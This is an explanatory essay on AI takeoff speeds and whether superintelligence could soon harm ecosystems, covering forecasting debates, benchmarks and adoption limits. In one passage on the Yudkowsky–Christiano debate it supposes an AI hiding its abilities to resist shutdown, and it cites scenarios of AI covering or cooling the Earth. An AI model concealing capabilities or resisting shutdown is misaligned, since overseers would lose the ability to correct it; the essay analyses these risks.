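# Whether fast capability jumps make superintelligence a near-term threat to ecosystems

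## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that clearly outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers expect AI to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in months or less, and fear that it could then disrupt ecosystems within months or years. Others expect AI to advance slowly, task by task, through ordinary engineering, and think that even a machine that surpasses people at intellectual work would have no quick way to reshape a forest or a sea. An ecosystem is a community of living things together with the physical conditions they depend on. A peat bog, for example, includes its waterlogged, acidic soil as well as its mosses and insects. The question is whether superintelligence threatens wild ecosystems in the near term, meaning within about ten years (by about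 2036).

People who warn of a fast transition usually focus on the danger to humanity and say little about nature. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, is mostly about human extinction, but two of the outcomes it describes would also ruin ecosystems. Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, expects data centres and solar panels to cover the entire surface of the Earth once superintelligence exists. In the other example, an AI cools the whole planet to save energy on cooling its computers. The explainer doesn't estimate how long either would take.

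Sceptics question different steps in the argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it absurd to suppose that AI research could go from clearly sub-human to obviously superhuman results in days or hours, because scientific and engineering projects do not run on such timescales. It allows that human-level AI might change this to some degree. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no particular threshold of ability deserves special significance, and that reaching AGI would have no immediate impact on the world.

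### The claim in four steps

Those are objections to separate parts of the claim, which has four:

1. AI capabilities jump, or accelerate until AI leaves human experts behind.
2. This happens soon, within about ten years.
3. Superior intelligence quickly becomes physical power, such as control over energy, factories, machines and land.
4. That power harms ecosystems, because the AI intends the harm, because it is indifferent to them, or because people give it orders that damage them.

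Any one of these steps can be false while the other three are true. AI could improve steadily and pass human experts only after a long period of visible progress. An explosive acceleration could come, but not until 2060. A superintelligence could spend years designing power stations that nobody has the permits, copper or crews to build. Or an AI with control over the physical world could leave wild places alone, or even restore them, because its owners wanted that or its own goals favoured it. The near-term claim requires all four steps, so it can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

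Ecosystems could still be harmed even if a step in the argument failed, because much of the argument is about timing. AI could improve gradually, run more and more of the industrial economy, and take land and water over several decades. Slow progress would give people longer to notice and respond, but it wouldn't protect ecosystems by itself.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out a similar chain of conditions for catastrophes in general. A superintelligent agent must exist, already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, quickly turn that knowledge into control, have enough of both to cause a catastrophe, and misuse them without delay. Luuk, who works in pharmaceutical research, considers acquiring knowledge the weak link wherever an AI has to run physical experiments, because greater intelligence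 doesn't remove the wait for results. That is a good reason for doubting sudden feats of nanotechnology. It is a weaker reason for doubting a sudden threat to habitats, because the chain requires no experiments when the knowledge already exists, and clearing a forest takes no new science, though an AI would still need to gain control of the machinery.

The opening step also combines two ideas. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the sudden emergence of AGI from an explosive aftermath, in which progress becomes much faster once AGI exists. AGI could emerge gradually and still have an explosive aftermath.

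### How developers build a model

Whether capabilities can jump depends partly on where they come from. A current AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or far more. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, computer code and images rather than programming its abilities one by one. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and doing that well takes a lot of knowledge about grammar, facts and how arguments work.

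In a later stage of training, the model attempts a large number of problems, a program grades the attempts, and training strengthens the ways of working that led to correct answers. This suits verifiable tasks, which are those whose results a computer can check automatically and with little computation. A proof checker can grade a formal proof, and a set of tests can grade a piece of software, often within seconds. No comparable program can grade a plan for restoring a wetland, because the result takes years to show and ecologists may disagree about what counts as success. For such work, developers rely on ratings by people or by other models.

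Models improve as developers add data and computing power and find better algorithms. "Compute" means the computing power used to train, test or run a model. The training compute of leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and staff checked. The review also describes the "scaling laws" that encourage spending on compute: each doubling of an input such as compute brings the same fractional improvement in performance. Steady gains therefore require inputs to grow exponentially, as they have for more than a decade.

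Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* combines compute and algorithms into "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If a developer uses four times as much compute and algorithms become three times as efficient, the new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on twelve times the original compute.

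AI itself can contribute to all of these inputs by writing training code, looking for more efficient algorithms, helping to design chips, and producing or checking data. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then contributes more in turn. A company whose engineers use AI to build the next AI has the beginnings of this loop, even if no program is rewriting itself. Sarma and colleagues reserve the term for AI that automates all or nearly all of AI research and development, whereas existing systems contribute in limited ways.

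An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. One reason to expect it, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, is that training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a company that had trained one automated researcher could immediately run a great many copies. But recursive self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

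### Where the idea came from

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the argument for an intelligence explosion to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described the mechanism in 1959. Good stated the argument in full in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could produce designs better than its own. He had no doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave people far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under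 control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. His argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly, because it leaves open how long each round of design would take.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave a reason to expect rapid progress. Natural selection works through trials on living animals, while people can run trials in their heads thousands of times faster. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would outpace people by a comparable margin. The analogy holds only as far as a mental trial can replace a real one, a point Luuk later insisted on. Going largely by the trend in computer hardware, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That range still has four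 years left, though Good's earlier date passed without such a machine. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a passage that Luuk quotes, that self-improvement would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less" once it passed a critical point.

### Fast, sudden and soon

"Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers classify its speed in incompatible ways. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Luuk uses only two categories, "fast" for up to a couple of weeks and "slow" for months to years. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Luuk's. For ecosystems, the useful distinction is between a fast takeoff of months or less and a slow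 one of years or more.

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even in Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy would grow more than six times as fast as it does now.

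Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for historical cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without an earlier doubling in four times that number. Kokotajlo found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Sparser records suggest that something similar happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard, but it still changed a great many ecosystems.

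The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how abrupt a "slow" takeoff could be. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and that AI output triples every year. Holding human output at 1, the arithmetic runs like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
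| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the small shortfall. The one-year doubling comes only afterwards, so this takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense. For a forest whose trees take decades to mature, the label hardly matters. (The test is also silent about what the new output consists of, and a strip mine does more to a forest than software does.)

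That table also contains no capability jump, because AI output triples every year throughout. A capability jump, also called a discontinuity, is a gain in AI ability much larger than the earlier trend predicted for the period. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. If a test score had been rising by ten points a year and a new model raised it by eighty, the jump would equal eight years of progress. The measured size depends on which past trend one extends, and AI Impacts acknowledges using judgment to choose it.

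Smooth progress can easily feel like a jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the long debate between gradualists and people who expect jumps, gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200, although the rate of progress is the same. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this general kind of growth "continuous, but fast". It applies the term to world output over the past 10,000 years, which follows a single accelerating trend even though the Industrial Revolution seems to come out of nowhere.

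The date of takeoff is a separate matter from its speed. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people hear "slow takeoff" and wrongly conclude that powerful AI is a long way off. A slow takeoff could instead mean that upheaval starts earlier, because in Christiano's picture weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence exists. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* recommends combining an early start with a gradual climb. A fast takeoff could begin in 2028 or in 2090, and only the earlier date would make it a near-term threat.

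"Fast" can also refer to either how quickly AI improves or how quickly its impact on the world grows. The slide deck on compute distinguishes the two, and ecosystems are affected by the second. Sarma and colleagues divide the time between a capability and its impact into three stages: the capability exists, companies build it into widely used products, and society measurably changes. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Anything that alters a river or a reef needs equipment on site, so factory electrification looks like the closer precedent, unless capable AI finds ways to speed up its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues leave that possibility open.

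## Is AI progress slow engineering, one task at a time?

For most of the history of AI, each success was limited to a single task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, twelve years after work on its forerunners began at Carnegie Mellon University. Image recognition improved abruptly in 2012, but only after researchers had paid online workers to label millions of photographs. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 after training on millions of positions from human games and then playing against itself. Each project took specialists years, and none of these systems was useful outside its own task.

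People who expect slow progress generalise from that record. They point out that for every new task, somebody has to choose the goal, collect the data and build the test that shows whether a system is improving. They argue that the resulting skill does not carry over to other tasks, so there is no single ability that could suddenly surge. Some also see intelligence as a set of skills suited to particular situations rather than as one quantity. If they are right, a program that becomes very good at mathematics is no closer to being able to run a mine or drain a marsh.

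DeepMind complicated this picture in 2017 with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules alone. It mastered chess in four hours, according to the Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. DeepMind used the same method for all three games but had to train a separate network for each, so skill at one game did not transfer to another. People who expect a fast takeoff are relying on similar but far more general methods.

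### The sceptics and their differences

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made the broadest case in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), arguing that a brain achieves nothing alone because it depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long on the sea floor. Chollet also argued that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, and that no individual can achieve much more than these allow. Science already improves itself, Chollet pointed out, since discoveries yield better instruments and methods, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, likewise describes intelligence as social and relational.

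The octopus example works well against an isolated machine, but less well against a model that has learned from much of the written record and has access to computers, the internet and a company's staff. Such a model starts with many of the outside resources Chollet had in mind.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in the same year, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, against inferring competence from performance. If a person can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that the person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether it is edible. An image-labelling program of 2017 could label the photograph but could not answer either question. Current models answer such questions easily, but the warning still applies to a model that passes a law exam and then mishandles a case. Brooks also argued that new technology spreads slowly wherever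 it involves physical equipment, because owners keep old machines running for decades.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, about two-thirds thought it would take more than 25, and a quarter said it would never come. The ten years ended in September 2026 without a superintelligence, as they had all predicted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a later AAAI survey in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

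Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, reputedly compared worrying about existential risk with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane say he expects AGI to arrive gradually, over several decades. These views concern timing and priorities, and are compatible with superintelligence eventually being dangerous.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questioned the idea that success at narrow tasks is a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quoted an old joke that this is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Mitchell argued that AI lacks common sense, which people acquire from having bodies and living among others, and that researchers underestimate it because it comes to them easily.

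Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, accepted that AI would become superhuman but doubted that it would be a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded job, such as designing a circuit or checking another design, and then stops. Some of the services would develop new ones. Together they could do, or learn to do, anything a superintelligent agent could, but no single system would have goals spanning all of that work. Progress would come task by task, but it need not be slow, because automated development could speed up the whole collection. This arrangement would make an AI that harms ecosystems in pursuit of its own goals less likely, but a logging company could still order superhuman surveying, machine design and legal work from separate services.

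### One model, many tasks

The AI industry has since moved towards general models, and claims that AI is narrow have quickly become outdated. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane wrote in 2025 that generative AI was still narrow, which they defined as handling precise tasks and lacking versatility. El Louadi repeated in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that current models "remain narrow". The leading models of 2026 are not narrow by that definition.

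Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes Fable coordinating more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days to write a working operating system, starting from an empty folder. Mythos attempted to model 34 capsids, protein shells that can carry a gene therapy into the body, and modelled 28 accurately. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Fable also solved two open problems in theoretical physics and controls a simulated two-armed robot better than most systems designed for robots. Anthropic says Fable's robot skills extend to tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model, which there would be no reason to expect if AI progressed one task at a time.

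In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps to learn how its lights and knob worked, then wrote six games for it. Mollick calls this kind of ability "jagged AGI" because the model still falls well behind people in important respects on many tasks.

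Bender (2026) objects in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" lumps together unrelated technologies, such as protein-structure prediction, chess programs and machine translation, and so suggests that a single technology does them all. The objection is historically correct, and specialised systems still do much of this work, but it is weaker now that a single system can model capsids, translate and write software.

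Human engineering still matters a lot, as results on the ARC-AGI-3 test show. The test belongs to a series that Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed about half as many actions per level as human players. It used OpenAI's own harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and carries out its actions. With the benchmark's standard harness, it scored 62.7%. The model therefore lost more than a third of its score without OpenAI's harness, though 62.7% on unfamiliar puzzles is still far more than a narrow system could achieve.

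El Louadi's better argument is that even when models improve through self-play or simulated evolution, people define the range of possible changes and the measure of success. This is still true of most of the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main experiments in automated AI research, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a set of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system decides which agents to keep by their scores on two programming benchmarks that people wrote. But relying on people to set the goals doesn't make progress slow, because one person can choose a benchmark in an afternoon and leave thousands of agents to work on it for a month.

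El Louadi also presents two trends as signs of ordinary engineering with diminishing returns, but neither is good evidence. The first is a smooth curve of model performance from 2012 to 2025. El Louadi calculated this curve by applying a scaling law to the growth in compute, so it would have been smooth however the models had performed. The second is a rise in research spending, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, alongside shrinking annual gains on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The gains had to shrink because the leading models were already close to 90% and no model can score above 100%.

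### Work that a computer can check, and work that it cannot

A Brookings commentary claimed in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level. That claim is now out of date. The commentary's observation that recent gains were concentrated in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where training can aim at a clear answer, has held up better. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

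Their main evidence is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further computing credits and web access. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

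The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent, although their own automated reviews had never recommended acceptance. When a review criticised the study's design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

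Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading a machine's work on their own question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary for Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the team acknowledges that it is known for a particular position on self-improvement and explains that it recruited collaborators with other views. Some of these collaborators doubt that the agents lacked creativity and think they got stuck on an early idea. Newer models have since come out. Still, a separate test by the research group Epoch AI points the same way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No" based on early evidence.

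Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. An early attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, asked AI to rebuild a web interface for an economic model with more than forty settings, well enough that the researcher, Anson Ho, would want to use it. AI failed this and Ho's other tasks, though he expected it to succeed by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests models on a larger set of recurring jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather the background and use the tools that a member of staff would, and Epoch judges its output by the same standard as human work. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

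In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models in a trial Epoch published in November met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the benchmarks did not reflect a large difference in how useful they were. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to have AI judge the quality of AI research.

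A model can have a high average score and still fail every task, because a report that meets four-fifths of the requirements may still be unusable. The tasks cover a few kinds of work at a single organisation, but they resemble the work that a superintelligence, as defined here, would need to do well. The best models of late 2026 don't yet do this work as well as ordinary competent staff.

AI does better on self-contained work. OpenAI's Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues tested models on tasks from 44 occupations and found that the best were approaching the level of industry experts. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that because such tasks are so well defined, high scores don't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index is a harder test made up of real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data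 analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

This evidence shows that the gap exists, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. A rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is a sixfold improvement on messy work, and Epoch's top score rose 17 points between October and November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* does find a widening gap in data from inside OpenAI, where the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied. That comparison shows that the forecasts were too high, but AI could still be improving quickly at open-ended work, from a low base.

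### Will the data run short?

AI could stay weak at open-ended work because developers have nothing to train it on. They can generate millions of mathematical problems, keep the ones whose answers pass a check, and train on them. For other skills, they often commission environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that human expertise is the main constraint. For example, to train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, the company needs experts in such attacks, and there are few to hire. McIntyre said that a developer who rushes the job will "just produce slop".

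This is a new form of the old task-by-task pattern. One model may have many skills, but specialists build much of its training one field at a time.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, thinks the shortage would slow an intelligence explosion even if AI could do a lot of research itself. Much of what researchers and engineers know exists only in their heads, or depends on studies nobody has run. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed expects that developers would first need months of recordings and that their first attempt to train on them would fail. He expects many such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

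Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, replies that AI needs a better way of learning, not a huge dataset for each field. People already have one, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with far less practice than a self-driving car needs. If an AI can quickly pick up law, computer games and drug discovery, it has probably acquired a general method of learning, and a small sample of human work might be enough to confirm that the method works in other fields. Money should help too, because AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to "find a way".

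The teenager's 20 hours come after some sixteen years of seeing, moving and judging distances, so the comparison is less favourable to human learning than it looks. Fable's success with unfamiliar robot tasks is still modest evidence for Davidson's view. Nobody knows whether a few months of automated research would produce a method that learns as efficiently as a person, or whether that would take a kind of breakthrough that automated researchers are bad at, as Reed guesses.

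Some data also takes time to collect. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discuss products such as self-driving cars, which have to learn from failures on real roads. The developer has to wait for those failures, and the public may not want to take part. An AI learning to manage a river catchment would face longer waits, since developers can't make floods and fish runs happen sooner. Destroying the catchment, like clearing a forest, would need little of that data.

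### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI would change the world slowly even if its abilities improved fast. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though they were transformative. Like Sarma and colleagues, they treat invention, product development and adoption as separate stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades.

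Adoption is slowest where mistakes are serious. The essay's example is a tool from the health-software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors who had already spotted the infection. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test the next tool slowly.

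In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected fast takeoff and called superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They concede more in their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani. All three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. Even if AI finds new drugs quickly, clinical trials take years. They would rather ask how to speed up the trials than assume that superintelligence will eliminate the delay or that nothing can reduce it.

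Critics think this underestimates how different AI is. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Their account also assumes that people and organisations stay in control and decide what to adopt. An AI acting on its own would not have to wait for a hospital board to approve it, though it would still need machines and energy.

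Even with people in control, caution may protect wild places less than it protects patients. A hospital that buys a bad sepsis tool harms its own patients and risks being sued. A company that uses AI to open mines faster, or to drain land for farming, mostly harms wildlife and people downstream, so it has little reason of its own to go slowly. The delay would have to come from permits, courts and the time it takes to move earth.

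## Do AI capabilities arrive in sudden jumps?

Permits and courts protect wild places better when people can anticipate threats to them. If AI gains abilities gradually, a system that can run part of a mining company will exist before one that can run all of it, and governments can learn from what the weaker system does to the land. If abilities arrive in jumps, the stronger system could appear while most experts still think it is decades away. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about which to expect.

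### The case for smooth progress and the case for thresholds

That year, the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a blog they both wrote for. Hanson thought AI would develop much as industry had. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and the world changed over a few decades, with no single moment when industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built something like a human mind, more compute and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected this to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be simulations of scanned human brains. That prediction looks wrong, because machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, but the argument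 for gradual progress doesn't depend on it.

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI capabilities would advance gradually, and debated Yudkowsky at length in 2021. He expects continuity mainly because anyone who can build a useful thing today could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. The worse version would usually still have been useful, so somebody would have built it. He therefore predicts that world output will double over four years before it doubles in one, but he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

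Yudkowsky answered that some inventions have no useful weaker version. Uranium can't sustain a chain reaction until enough of it is brought together, and then a bomb can destroy a city. He saw another threshold between chimpanzees and humans. He also thought people might miss a gradual approach even if there was one. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, so AI could become dangerous without first raising economic growth. He has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. An AI that expected people to shut it down could also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to resist.

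World output is still growing at an ordinary rate, even though AI has now proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. There has therefore been little warning in economic statistics, as Yudkowsky expected. But slow adoption explains this equally well without a capability threshold.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

In 2020 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts reported searching 37 historical trends for jumps, including the height of the tallest structure, the span of the longest bridge and the time a message took to cross the Atlantic. They called a jump large if it equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the result held under other reasonable readings of the data.

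Ten events passed both tests, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons. Large jumps do happen, then, but ten events in 37 trends probably overstates how common they are in technology generally, because AI Impacts looked for trends in which people suspected jumps.

Sudden jumps also happen for different reasons. Nuclear weapons relied on a new physical process, which raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so even this case depends on the measure. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, used ordinary iron and steam, but its backers paid for a ship much larger than anyone had built before. It lost money, and about forty years passed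 before anyone launched a longer one. A jump that comes from spending can bring later progress forward without making progress faster in the long run.

### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described what looked like jumps in the abilities of language models. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but scores began to climb steeply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

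Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that scoring methods had created many of the apparent jumps in AI capabilities. One arithmetic test, for example, gave marks only for completely correct answers. When they measured how close each answer was to the correct one, performance improved smoothly as models got larger. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

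Simple arithmetic reproduces the effect. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability 0.8, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the probability for each step rises to 0.95, the chance of success is about 60%.

| Chance of getting each step right | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
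| 90% | 35% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On the hundred-step task, a model could improve for years with no visible result, then go from almost always failing to succeeding reliably over the last few percentage points of per-step accuracy. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never notices them. A model that checks its own work can succeed at long tasks with a much higher error rate per step, and learning to check could produce a steep rise in its success rate.

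Partial credit makes progress easier to predict, but thresholds still matter because many practical tasks are all-or-nothing. A mining company still needs its engineers if an AI can plan nine-tenths of a mine correctly, but it may not need them if the AI can plan the whole mine.

Lenient scoring causes the opposite problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Notes* that the people who maintain the software used in a standard coding test would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the test's automatic checks. A model can therefore appear to cross a threshold on a benchmark some time before its work is good enough for its users.

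### How researchers measure the trend

A single test is a poor guide to long-run progress because models soon reach the top of it, often within two years of its release, as Sarma and colleagues note. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates an ability C for each model, along with a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

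expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. The units are arbitrary, but a ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The formula also shows how a steady rise in ability can look sudden on one test. On a benchmark with an illustrative slope of 0.4, a model five points below the benchmark's difficulty would score 12%, and a model five points above it would score 88%. The leading models now gain ten points, enough to cover that range, in under nine months.

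METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which an AI agent is estimated to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time and finds where it crosses 50%. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, though the model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. Its success varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

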